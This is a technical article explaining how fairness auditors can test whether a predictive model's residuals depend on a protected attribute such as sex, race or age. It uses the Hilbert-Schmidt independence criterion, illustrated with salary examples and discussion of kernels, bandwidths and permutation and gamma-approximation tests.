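# Testing model residuals for dependence on a protected attribute with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

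## What an audit of residuals asks

A fairness audit checks whether a predictive model treats people differently according to sex, race, age or another characteristic that should not affect the decision. Most fairness measures suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, where an auditor can compare approval rates between groups. A model that predicts a quantity, such as a salary or the loss on a loan, has no single rate to compare, so auditors often check for statistical independence instead. Two variables are independent when the distribution of one is the same whatever the value of the other. One statistic for checking this is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect dependence of any form. Before computing it, an auditor has to decide which variables should be independent of each other.

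Auditing errors is older than the debate about fairness in machine learning. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary, who studied the fairness of tests for Black and white students, considered a test biased for a subgroup if predictions made from it were consistently too high or too low for its members. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), she compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of such bias. Her definition covers only the average error in each group.

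Suppose a company uses a model to predict its employees' salaries. For each employee, Y is the actual salary and Ŷ is the model's prediction. The model residual is R = Y − Ŷ, which is positive when the employee earns more than predicted. The protected attribute A is sex. The legitimate features X are those the auditor accepts as grounds for differences in pay, such as job grade and experience. The model may also use inputs outside X, such as career gaps. The same notation applies to lending, where Y could be the loss on a loan and X could be income and existing debt.

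The audit is still needed when A is left out of the model's inputs, because a model can infer A from other features, such as sex from a career gap. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), which used synthetic card-spending data from Mastercard, found strong dependencies between the protected attributes and the remaining features.

### Three null hypotheses

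A null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test is designed to refute. In a fairness audit, it usually states that some form of dependence is absent, and the salary example allows at least three versions. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of".

*Output independence*, Ŷ ⊥ A, also called demographic parity, means that men and women receive the same distribution of predicted salaries. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is correlated with A. They also object that it lets a decision-maker accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match.

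*Residual independence*, R ⊥ A, means that the model's errors have the same distribution for men and women, including the average, spread and tails. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) call this error parity in *Error Parity Fairness*. The predictions may still differ between the sexes as much as actual salaries do.

*Conditional independence*, Ŷ ⊥ A given X, means that among people of the same grade and experience, the predictions have the same distribution for both sexes. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) call this conditional parity in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*. Their example is a woman at a consulting firm who compares her treatment with that of men in her own position, and so accepts that the firm may pay other positions differently. Many tests of this hypothesis also use residuals, but these come from regressing Ŷ on X and are different from R.

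Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds, which conditions on the outcome instead of the legitimate features: Ŷ ⊥ A given Y. Among people who actually earn €50,000, the model must give men and women the same distribution of predictions. Their definition covers continuous outcomes, although they work mostly with binary ones. Equalized odds is easy to confuse with residual independence, but neither implies the other in general. Once Y is fixed, Ŷ and R determine each other, so equalized odds requires equal error distributions at every salary level, whereas residual independence pools all the levels. Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe error parity as conforming to the principle of equal opportunity. This describes its spirit fairly, but the two conditions are not equivalent. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) sets out a further criterion, sufficiency or calibration within groups,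 which swaps the roles of outcome and prediction: Y ⊥ A given Ŷ.

Crude models make it easiest to see how far these conditions differ. Suppose a firm pays men €50,000 on average and women €45,000, with the same spread around each average. Part of the gap arises because fewer women hold the higher grades, and part because the firm pays women less within each grade. Let X be the grade alone.

| What the model predicts | Ŷ ⊥ A | R ⊥ A | Ŷ ⊥ A given X | Ŷ ⊥ A given Y |
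|---|---|---|---|---|
| €47,500 for everyone | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| the average salary for the person's sex | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| the average salary for the person's grade | fails | fails | holds | fails, barring coincidence |
| the person's exact salary | fails | holds | fails | holds |

The model that uses only sex passes an audit of its residuals. So does the model that reproduces the payroll exactly, including the underpayment, because its residuals are all zero. An audit of R treats Y as correct, so Gursoy and Kakadiaris require reliable and unbiased outcome data. R is the wrong variable to test when the salaries themselves are under suspicion.

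Any model that computes its output from X alone satisfies conditional parity automatically, whatever X contains. Testing for it is therefore informative only if the model uses something beyond X, or if the auditor tests Y instead of Ŷ and so examines the payroll rather than the model.

Real institutions produce similar divergences. In autumn 1973 the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, yet adjusting for department revealed a small, statistically significant bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Ritov and his co-authors use the case to show that conditional parity and demographic parity do not imply each other. Disparities within departments can also cancel out in the total. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, reports something close to this cancelling.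 Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, with no significant disparity, while salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The comparison is loose because the overall figure concerns hiring and the sector figures concern pay, but an auditor who checked only the hiring total would have missed the salary gaps.

The result of a conditional audit therefore depends on the choice of X, which cannot be settled mathematically. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) argues that the justification for the conditioning variables has to come from outside the formula. The law provides part of that justification. Under the EU's pay transparency directive, a reported gender pay gap above 5% that an employer cannot justify by objective, gender-neutral criteria leads to a joint pay review, according to the European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women*. (In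 September 2026, 22 member states had yet to transpose the directive fully, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale*.) In insurance, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) sets two conditions for a permitted variable: it must capture genuine differences in expected loss consistently across groups, and it must not act as a proxy for the protected attribute. A variable can explain real differences and still be a proxy. Job grade does explain pay, for example, but if the firm promotes men more readily, conditioning on grade hides part of the disparity the auditor is looking for. Conditional parity tests almost nothing if X contains a near-perfect proxy for A, and it reduces to demographic parity if X contains no variables.

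### Levels, errors and power

Suppose the auditor chooses residual independence and finds that women's average residual in a sample of n employees is €600 below men's. Some gap would arise by chance, so the auditor uses a permutation test to estimate how large such gaps tend to be. The auditor shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" among the employees thousands of times and recomputes the gap after each shuffle. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the model is fair. The auditor estimates it by the share of shuffles that give a gap of €600 or more in either direction.

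The auditor fixes a level in advance, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, or false alarm. A test is valid at the 5% level if the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% when the null hypothesis is true. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a Type II error, and power is the probability of avoiding this error when dependence exists.

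High power is of little use in a test that often raises false alarms. In *FairTree*, Debelak (2026) simulated prediction errors for two groups of equal size and compared several methods for finding differences between them. With 100 observations, an existing tool called SliceLine, tuned for sensitivity, flagged a difference in 95.0% of data sets that contained a small one and in 94.3% of those that contained none. One of Debelak's own tests kept its false alarm rate below 5% at every sample size. Its power to detect a mean difference of 0.2, against a standard deviation of 0.5, rose from 11% with 100 observations to 43% with 200 and 94% with 500.

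At n = 100, Debelak's test would have missed the difference almost nine times in ten, so a failure to reject does not establish that a model is fair. Gursoy and Kakadiaris nevertheless count a system as fair if its error distributions do not differ significantly. With very large samples, a test can reject because of differences too small to matter. Gursoy and Kakadiaris tested five forecasts of US county-level COVID-19 cases, each with at least 44,000 predictions, and rejected equal error distributions for all five. In the combined forecast, the standard deviation of the percentage errors was 33% for counties with a larger white share of the population and 36% for the others. The difference was significant, but they concede that most of the differences in spread were small and perhaps inconsequential.

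Whether a rejection is a false alarm also depends on which null hypothesis the auditor means to test. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a strong null hypothesis, that two distributions are identical, from a weak one, that some summary such as the mean is equal. Shuffling labels gives an exact test of the strong hypothesis. When used to test the weak one, it can reject far too often, because a difference in spread may trigger a rejection even when the means are equal. The paper addresses this by dividing the statistic by an estimate of its standard deviation (studentizing).

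### Equal averages, unequal errors

Cleary's criterion compares average errors, and many later audits do the same. Here is what such a comparison can miss. Let the salary model overpredict by €8,000 for half of the women and underpredict by €8,000 for the other half, while for men the errors are €2,000 in each direction. The average residual is zero in both groups. The correlation between R and A is zero as well, because for a binary attribute, with p the share of people for whom A = 1,

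Cov(R, A) = p(1 − p) × (E[R | A = 1] − E[R | A = 0]),

and the difference in means on the right vanishes. Even so, R depends on A as strongly as it could: anyone who knows the size of an error knows the person's sex. If the company sets pay by the model, women's salaries become something of a lottery.

Debelak counts both kinds of difference as violations of fairness. In Debelak's example, an automated essay-marking system may score non-native speakers systematically too low, or it may grade some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, documented the second problem in consumer credit by linking credit reports for 50 million US consumers to mortgage and demographic records. They estimated that the noise in credit scores, as signals of default risk, had a standard deviation 2.2 times higher for minority mortgage applicants than for others.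 Fitting separate models for each group barely helped. Differences in the underlying credit files, such as short histories and few loans, explained about half of the gap in predictive power. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise would cut disparities in approval rates by roughly half, so unequal spread can have large consequences even when scores don't misjudge any group's risk on average.

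An auditor could catch the salary example by comparing average absolute errors instead, but that comparison would miss other differences. For example, a few women might be paid far less than predicted while many others earn slightly more than predicted, with the mean and variance of women's errors both matching men's. Gursoy and Kakadiaris compare whole error distributions, and only then look at mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis to find out what differs. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, prefer to test averages because they consider such criteria easier to interpret and more widely used. A difference in means does show which group the model favours and by how much, whereas a finding of dependence has no direction. The same choice arises when the audit takes X into account. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024),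 in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, aim to equalise the full conditional distributions, while other methods equalise only averages or related quantities.

Comparing distributions group by group also requires groups, so the auditor has to cut an attribute such as age into bands. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes*, object that this introduces arbitrary thresholds, leaves less data in each group and discards the ordering. Correlation needs no bands, but it can miss dependence. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a model whose errors were random noise divided by the square of a continuous protected attribute, so the errors were most spread out where the attribute was smallest. The errors and the attribute were uncorrelated but strongly dependent. In one version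 of the simulation, the correlation-based permutation test in FairTest, an open-source auditing package, rejected independence about 1% of the time at the 5% level, less often than a test that ignored the data and rejected at random. Studentizing the correlation raised the rate to 5%, which is no better than chance. DiCiccio and colleagues attribute the remaining lack of power to the choice of statistic; correlation cannot detect a dependence that lies entirely in the spread of the errors.

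## How HSIC measures dependence

In the salary example with equal average errors but unequal spreads, an auditor who suspected that the spreads differed could check by correlating the squared errors with sex. HSIC is for auditors who don't know which transformation to try. It adds up the squared covariances between many functions of R and many functions of A. Arthur Gretton, Olivier Bousquet, Alexander Smola and Bernhard Schölkopf introduced it in 2005, in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. The derivation below uses R, but Ŷ or Y can take its place.

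### Kernels, features and covariances

A kernel scores how similar two observations are. For two residuals r and r′, the Gaussian kernel

k(r, r′) = exp(−(r − r′)² / (2σ²))

is 1 when they are equal and close to 0 when they lie several bandwidths σ apart. Not every similarity score qualifies as a kernel. It must equal an inner product of features, k(r, r′) = ⟨φ(r), φ(r′)⟩, where the feature map φ turns each residual into a list of numbers. The quadratic kernel (1 + rr′)², for instance, multiplies out to 1 + 2rr′ + r²r′², which is the inner product of (1, √2 r, r²) and (1, √2 r′, r′²). An auditor who uses it is therefore working with both the residual and its square. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features. Expanding exp(rr′/σ²) as a power series gives

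φⱼ(r) = exp(−r²/(2σ²)) × (r/σ)ʲ / √(j!), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) gives such infinite lists a precise meaning. It contains every weighted sum of the functions k(·, r) and the limits of those sums. The feature of a residual r is the function φ(r) = k(·, r), which gives the similarity of each point to r. The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of any function f in it with the feature of r equals the function's value at r, or ⟨f, k(·, r)⟩ = f(r). Averaging over the residuals gives E[f(R)] = ⟨f, μ_R⟩, where μ_R = E[φ(R)] is their average feature, or mean embedding.

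The protected attribute gets its own kernel l and feature map ψ. The cross-covariance operator combines the two:

C = E[(φ(R) − μ_R) ⊗ (ψ(A) − μ_A)].

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every feature of R by every feature of A. With finitely many features, C is an ordinary matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between feature i of R and feature j of A. In general, ⟨f, Cg⟩ = Cov(f(R), g(A)) for any functions f and g in the two spaces. If R and A are independent, all these covariances are zero.

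HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of C, which equals the sum of C's squared singular values. If C is a matrix, this is also the sum of its squared entries. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues describe a related criterion that uses only the largest singular value. If both kernels are linear, with k(r, r′) = rr′ and l(a, a′) = aa′, each variable has a single feature and HSIC reduces to Cov(R, A)².

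### The formula and its estimates

An auditor can compute HSIC without ever listing the features. Since C = E[φ(R) ⊗ ψ(A)] − μ_R ⊗ μ_A, its squared norm expands like (a − b)², and the inner product of φ(r) ⊗ ψ(a) with φ(r′) ⊗ ψ(a′) is simply k(r, r′) l(a, a′). Let (R′, A′) belong to a second employee drawn independently of the first. Then

HSIC(R, A) = E[k(R, R′) l(A, A′)] + E[k(R, R′)] E[l(A, A′)] − 2 E[ E_R′[k(R, R′)] × E_A′[l(A, A′)] ],

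where E_R′ and E_A′ average over the second employee only. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) gives a shorter form, the expected product of two centred kernels. Centring means subtracting from the similarity of two employees each one's average similarity to everybody, then adding back the overall average. HSIC is large when pairs of employees with unusually similar errors also tend to be unusually similar in the protected attribute.

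For a sample, the auditor fills an n × n matrix K with the values k(rᵢ, rⱼ) and a matrix L with the values l(aᵢ, aⱼ). The matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of ones, does the centring. The standard estimate is

trace(KHLH) / n².

Some authors divide by (n − 1)² instead. Neither version requires the auditor to estimate a probability density or sort the residuals into bins.

This estimate is biased upwards because it compares every employee with themselves. Suppose both kernels equal 1 for identical observations. Under independence, according to Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, the estimate then averages about (1 − ‖μ_R‖²)(1 − ‖μ_A‖²)/n, where ‖μ_R‖² is the average similarity of two random residuals. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, removed the bias by setting the diagonals of both matrices to zero. With K₀ and L₀ for the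 resulting matrices, their estimate is

[ trace(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK₀L₀1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

Its average over repeated samples is exactly the population HSIC, so when the population value is zero it often comes out negative.

Song and colleagues also proved that, for kernels with values between 0 and 1, this estimate falls within 8√(log(2/δ)/n) of the population value with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), and Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó proved in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) that, under mild conditions, no estimator of the norm of C can converge faster in the worst case. The bound is too loose to be useful for samples of realistic size. With 1,000 employees and δ = 0.05, it allows an error of 0.49, about twice the largest value that HSIC can reach for a binary attribute with the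 kernels used below.

Computing time grows with n². For 50,000 employees, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Kalinke and Szabó (2023), in *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, approximate the features using a random subsample. They prove that a subsample of about √n observations, or about 224 employees here, preserves the n^(−1/2) rate.

### Two groups

For a binary attribute, HSIC reduces to a comparison of two distributions. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be the share of women, and let l be the equality kernel, which is 1 for two people of the same sex and 0 otherwise. Its features are the two indicators ψ(A) = (1 − A, A). Subtracting their means leaves (A − p) × (−1, 1). The operator C therefore holds the covariances between φ(R) and A twice, once with the sign reversed, and

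HSIC(R, A) = 2 ‖Cov(φ(R), A)‖².

Applying the earlier formula for the covariance with a binary attribute to every feature at once gives

HSIC(R, A) = 2p²(1 − p)² ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average features of women's and men's residuals. The distance ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It gets its name from an equivalent definition: the largest difference between the two groups' averages of f(R) over all functions f in the RKHS with norm at most 1. Its square needs only average similarities:

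MMD² = E[k(R₁, R₁′)] + E[k(R₀, R₀′)] − 2 E[k(R₁, R₀)],

with R₁ and R₁′ drawn independently from the women's residuals and R₀ and R₀′ from the men's.

Four employees are enough to see HSIC pick up what correlation misses. Let the residuals, in thousands of euros, be 2 and −2 for two women and 0 and 0 for two men. Both groups average zero, so the correlation between R and A is zero. Take the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/4), where d is the difference between two residuals. The matrix K is:

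| | 2 (woman) | −2 (woman) | 0 (man) | 0 (man) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 (woman)** | 1 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| **−2 (woman)** | 0.018 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| **0 (man)** | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1 | 1 |
| **0 (man)** | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1 | 1 |

The average similarity is 0.509 among the women, 1 among the men and 0.368 between the groups, so MMD² = 0.509 + 1 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.773. With p = ½, HSIC = 2 × ¼ × ¼ × 0.773 ≈ 0.097. The trace formula gives the same value. Centring L turns its ones into ½ and its zeros into −½, so trace(KHLH) is half the difference between the sum of the within-group entries of K and the sum of the between-group entries. This is (6.037 − 2.943)/2 = 1.547, and dividing by n² = 16 gives 0.097.

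The MMD also partly addresses the complaint that a finding of dependence has no direction. The function that attains the maximum is proportional to μ₁ − μ₀, so its value at r is proportional to the average similarity of the women's residuals to r minus that of the men's. In the example, the difference is 0.14 at ±2 and −0.63 at 0, which indicates that large errors are more typical of the women and errors near zero are more typical of the men. An auditor can show a plot of this function next to the HSIC value.

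An HSIC value such as 0.097 means little until a test compares it with the values that chance produces. There are three ways to split these four employees into two pairs. The biased estimate is 0.097 for the actual split and 0.061 for each of the other two, even though both of those put one large error and one zero in each group. The unbiased estimate is 0.094 for the actual split and −0.047 for each of the others, so the average over all three splits is exactly zero.

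The factor 2p²(1 − p)² matters in fairness work because protected groups are often small. It is 0.125 when the groups are of equal size and 0.016 when one group makes up a tenth of the workforce. The same difference between two error distributions therefore gives an HSIC nearly eight times lower in the second case, so a firm with few women could look fairer than one with many. Using another kernel on a binary attribute only multiplies HSIC by the constant (l(1, 1) + l(0, 0) − 2l(0, 1))/2. Song and colleagues chose labels inversely proportional to group size, which cancels the group shares and makes HSIC proportional to MMD², but reporting MMD² itself is simpler.

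### Which dependence a kernel can detect

Independence always makes HSIC zero. The converse holds when both kernels are characteristic, meaning that two different distributions never have the same average features. The linear kernel is not characteristic, since its only feature is r and its average feature is the mean. The quadratic kernel adds only the variance, so it would miss a difference in which a few women earn far less than predicted but the mean and variance of women's residuals match the men's. Szabó and Sriperumbudur (2017), in *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels*, list the Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels among those that are characteristic for numerical data. The equality kernel is also characteristic for a categorical attribute, because its average features are the category shares, which determine the distribution.

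Gretton and his co-authors first proved that zero HSIC implies independence for universal kernels, whose RKHSs can approximate any continuous function, on bounded, closed domains. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) uses a theorem by Russell Lyons to show that each of the two kernels only needs to be characteristic on its own variable.

With a linear kernel on both variables, HSIC depends only on their covariances, and zero covariance guarantees independence only when the variables are jointly Gaussian, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) points out. With a linear kernel on the residuals and a characteristic kernel on A, HSIC detects any variation in the average residual with A, such as predictions that are too high for the youngest and oldest employees and too low for those in between, but it does not detect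 differences in spread. In *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019) call a model fair in expectation if its average output does not vary with A. They warn that a model can meet this condition even if the top 10% of predicted earners are all of one sex.

A characteristic kernel still gives some differences more weight than others. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues note that HSIC with Gaussian kernels is equivalent to older statistics that compare characteristic functions, the Fourier transforms of distributions. The Gaussian kernel's weights fall off quickly at high frequencies, so a difference between two groups that appears only at scales much finer than σ adds almost nothing to HSIC. The population value is still positive, but an auditor may need a very large sample to distinguish it from zero.

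### Ethnicity, age and combinations of attributes

With more than two groups, the equality kernel gives

HSIC(R, A) = Σ p_g² ‖μ_g − μ_R‖²,

where p_g is the share of group g and μ_g its average feature. Each group's residuals are compared with everyone's, and the squared share is the weight. A group that makes up 2% of the workforce gets a weight of 0.0004, so a model could treat it very differently without raising HSIC much. The same weakness appears in a guarantee by Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*. They bound the largest gap between any two groups' average classifier outputs by a multiple of the square root of HSIC, computed with linear kernels on the classifier's features and on group indicators. The multiple includes a factor of up to √2 divided by the smallest group's share, or about 71 for a group of 2%. A low HSIC guarantees little about very small groups.

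For age, a Gaussian kernel doesn't require grouping employees into bands, and it treats a 40-year-old as more similar to a 42-year-old than to a 60-year-old. The equality kernel would be a serious mistake for an attribute that takes a different value for every employee, such as an exact date of birth, because L would be the identity matrix and trace(KHLH) would stay the same however the auditor shuffled the dates among the employees.

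An auditor can test sex and race together by adding or multiplying their kernels. Adding them gives the sum of the two separate HSIC values, because HSIC is linear in l. Multiplying them gives the equality kernel on the combined groups, which can also detect dependence that appears only when sex and race are considered jointly. Suppose a model overpredicts by €1,000 for Black women and white men and underpredicts by €1,000 for Black men and white women, and all four groups are the same size. The residuals are independent of sex and of race separately, so the summed kernel gives zero, while the product kernel gives a positive value. However, the combined groups are smaller and carry less weight. Multiplication also works for attributes of different types, such as an equality kernel for sex and a Gaussian kernel for age.

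HSIC also has a version for three or more variables, which Kalinke and Szabó's approximation covers, but it suits a different null hypothesis because it is zero only if all the variables are mutually independent. Applied to residuals, sex and age, it would be positive in any firm where the women are younger than the men, even if the model's errors were unrelated to either. Szabó and Sriperumbudur showed that this version also needs stronger assumptions, since characteristic kernels on the individual variables no longer suffice, although universal kernels do.

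### Bandwidth and units

The bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel determines which residuals count as similar. As Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) explain in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, the kernel matrix K tends to the identity matrix as the bandwidth goes to zero, provided no two residuals are equal, and to a matrix of ones as it goes to infinity. In either limit, K contains no information about the data. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), which uses HSIC to check whether a model has forgotten part of its training data, tested 20 bandwidths. Very small ones gave unstable or poor results, and very large ones reduced accuracy.

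The usual choice is the median rule: set the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of observations. Among the four employees, the distances are 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, so the median is 2. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−d²/σ²) and set σ to the median, which gives the kernel exp(−d²/4) used above. Other authors write exp(−d²/(2σ²)), and Garreau and colleagues divide the median squared distance by 2 before using it. These conventions all go by the same name but give different values:

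| Kernel on the four residuals | HSIC |
|---|---|
| linear, rr′ | 0 |
| quadratic, (1 + rr′)² | 2 |
| exp(−d²/2), median rule of Garreau and colleagues | 0.154 |
| exp(−d²/4), median rule of Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues | 0.097 |
| exp(−d²/8), median rule with 2σ² in the denominator | 0.044 |

An HSIC value is therefore uninterpretable unless the auditor states the kernel, the bandwidth and the divisor.

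Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues add that HSIC depends on the units of measurement. With the kernel fixed at exp(−d²/4), HSIC for the four residuals is 0.097 in thousands of euros, 0.188 in euros and less than a trillionth in millions of euros. The median rule removes this problem because changing the units scales each distance and the median distance by the same factor, so K stays the same.

The rule fails for a binary attribute coded as 0 and 1. If the groups differ clearly in size, more than half of all pairs belong to the same group, so the median distance is zero and the Gaussian kernel is undefined. The equality kernel avoids this problem because it has no bandwidth. High-dimensional data cause other problems. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) uses HSIC to rank a model's inputs by influence. It attributes the failure of such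 rankings in high dimensions to numerical instability in the biased estimate, and proposes a bandwidth that scales with the number of inputs. This issue rarely arises with residuals and one or two protected attributes, but it could matter to an auditor who tests a long vector of outputs.

### Normalised versions and distance covariance

To make values easier to compare, some authors divide HSIC by its largest possible value given each variable's dependence on itself:

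nHSIC(R, A) = HSIC(R, A) / √(HSIC(R, R) × HSIC(A, A)).

The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.62 for the four employees. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this ratio HSIC. Szabó and Sriperumbudur use the same name for the unsquared norm, which is 0.31 here. Readers comparing published values have to check which quantity each author means.

Normalisation does not remove the bias in small samples. The two other splits of the four employees still score 0.39, even though they balance the errors between the groups. Normalisation also does not fully correct for group size. With an equality kernel on a binary attribute, √HSIC(A, A) equals 2p(1 − p), so the normalised value is p(1 − p) MMD² / √HSIC(R, R). One factor of p(1 − p) remains, so a small minority still lowers the score.

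A more thorough alternative rescales the features. The normalised cross-covariance operator (NOCCO) multiplies C on each side by the inverse square root of that variable's own covariance operator, much as dividing a covariance by two standard deviations gives a correlation. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues adopted it because it is less sensitive to the kernel's parameters. Liu and colleagues used the same operator as the basis of their fairness measure for several protected attributes of mixed types. Rescaling also amplifies features that barely vary in the sample, so in practice the inverses need regularisation, which adds a setting for the auditor to choose.

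Statisticians developed a closely related measure, distance covariance, without kernels. It multiplies the centred distances between pairs of residuals by the centred distances between the same pairs' attributes, and averages the products. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that squared distance covariance is exactly four times HSIC with the kernel

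k(r, r′) = ½(|r| + |r′| − |r − r′|)

on the residuals and its counterpart on the attribute. For the four employees, the squared distance covariance is 0.25. There is no bandwidth to choose, but the value still grows with the units of R, and the usual remedy is a normalised version called distance correlation. Distance covariance also requires the variables to have finite moments, whereas HSIC with a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian exists for any distribution, however extreme the largest errors. Sejdinovic and colleagues showed that ordinary distance is only one member of a family, in which the distances are raised to a power q between 0 and 2, and that other members can give more powerful tests. At q = 2 the kernel becomes rr′, and the statistic goes back to detecting only differences in averages.

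## When an HSIC value counts as evidence

To decide whether an HSIC value such as the four employees' 0.097 is evidence of dependence, an auditor needs to know which values occur when R and A are independent.

### HSIC under independence and under dependence

In 2007, Gretton and colleagues worked out the large-sample distribution of the biased estimate, trace(KHLH)/n². If R and A are independent, n times the estimate tends to a weighted sum

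λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + λ₃z₃² + …,

where the z's are independent standard normal variables, so each square has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The weights depend on both kernels and on the distributions of R and A. Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *A fast and accurate kernel-based independence test*, write each weight as an eigenvalue of the centred kernel on R times an eigenvalue of the centred kernel on A. As in principal component analysis, each eigenvalue is the variance of the kernel features along one direction.

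Suppose a large firm employs equal numbers of men and women, and the model's residuals are −2, 0 and 2 (in thousands of euros) in the same proportions as among the four employees. With the same Gaussian kernel, the centred kernel on R has two nonzero eigenvalues, 0.245 for the sign of the error and 0.193 for its size. The equality kernel on a binary attribute has only one, 2p(1 − p), which is ½ here. Under independence, n × HSIC therefore behaves like 0.123z₁² + 0.097z₂², which exceeds 0.66 in 5% of samples. The 5% threshold for HSIC is 0.66/n, or 0.0066 for 100 employees and 0.00066 for 1,000.

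If R and A are dependent, the estimate converges to the positive population value, and its error is approximately normal with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ depends on the kernels and the joint distribution. The threshold falls in proportion to 1/n, so a large enough sample will reveal any dependence the kernels can detect.

An auditor cannot look up the threshold in a table, because it comes from a weighted sum whose weights depend on unknown distributions. The two usual solutions are to shuffle the data or to approximate the sum with a simpler distribution.

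### The permutation test

The permutation test works for HSIC as it did for the gap in average residuals. The auditor shuffles the values of A, recomputes HSIC, and repeats this B times. Each recomputation only requires reordering the rows and columns of L. To get the p-value, the auditor counts the shuffles that gave at least the observed HSIC, adds 1, and divides by B + 1.

The added 1 counts the original data as one of the possible arrangements. If R and A are independent, every arrangement is equally likely, so the observed one ranks among the top 5% at most 5% of the time. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) proves that the Type I error stays at or below the chosen level for every sample size and every B, and that with universal kernels the power tends to 1 as the sample grows. But if B is below 19, the test can never reject at the 5% level, because the smallest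 possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Each shuffle takes about n² operations, so the full test takes about Bn².

For the four employees, an auditor can list every possible labelling by sex. There are three ways to split the employees into pairs, and each gives two labellings, since either pair could be the women. Only the two labellings from the actual split reach an HSIC of 0.097, so the p-value is 2/6, or 1/3. No result from two men and two women could give a smaller p-value, because swapping the sexes always gives the same HSIC.

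If the same pattern appears among eight employees (two women with residuals of 2, two women with −2 and four men with 0), HSIC is still 0.097, but only 2 of the 70 possible labellings give a value that high, so the p-value falls to 0.029. The weighted chi-squared sum gives a p-value of 0.030 for these eight employees, very close to the correct value, but 0.17 for the original four, about half the correct value.

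### The gamma approximation

To avoid the shuffling, Gretton and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. The mean of HSIC under independence is the upward bias given earlier. The variance is approximately

2(n − 4)(n − 5) / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)) × HSIC(R, R) × HSIC(A, A).

The auditor estimates the mean and variance from K and L, sets the gamma distribution's shape to mean²/variance and its scale to variance/mean, and rejects independence if the observed HSIC is above the 95th percentile. This takes about n² operations. For the large firm above, the threshold for n × HSIC is 0.66, the same as the weighted sum gives.

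Gretton and colleagues compared the two versions on dependent but uncorrelated data. They drew two independent variables from benchmark distributions and rotated the pair by an angle between 0 and 45 degrees. At 0 the variables remain independent, and the dependence becomes easier to detect as the angle grows. To make the problem harder, they added noise dimensions to each variable and then mixed all the dimensions, giving vectors of dimension 1, 2 or 4. Sample sizes ranged from 128 to 2,048, with 500 repetitions per setting and 200 shuffles per permutation test.

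The experiments also included two older tests. The contingency-table test divides the space into cells and compares the count in each cell with the count expected under independence. The functional-correlation test checks a limited set of functions of the two variables for correlation, and applies only in one dimension. Both did poorly with 128 observations. With 512 observations in one dimension, they came close to the HSIC tests, and the contingency-table test did slightly better than the functional-correlation test. In four dimensions, the contingency-table test never rejected independence, even with 2,048 observations. The HSIC tests were unreliable at small angles but generally did well near 45 degrees, except with 128 observations in two dimensions. The gamma and permutation versions performed identically, and the gamma version took about a hundredth of the computing time.

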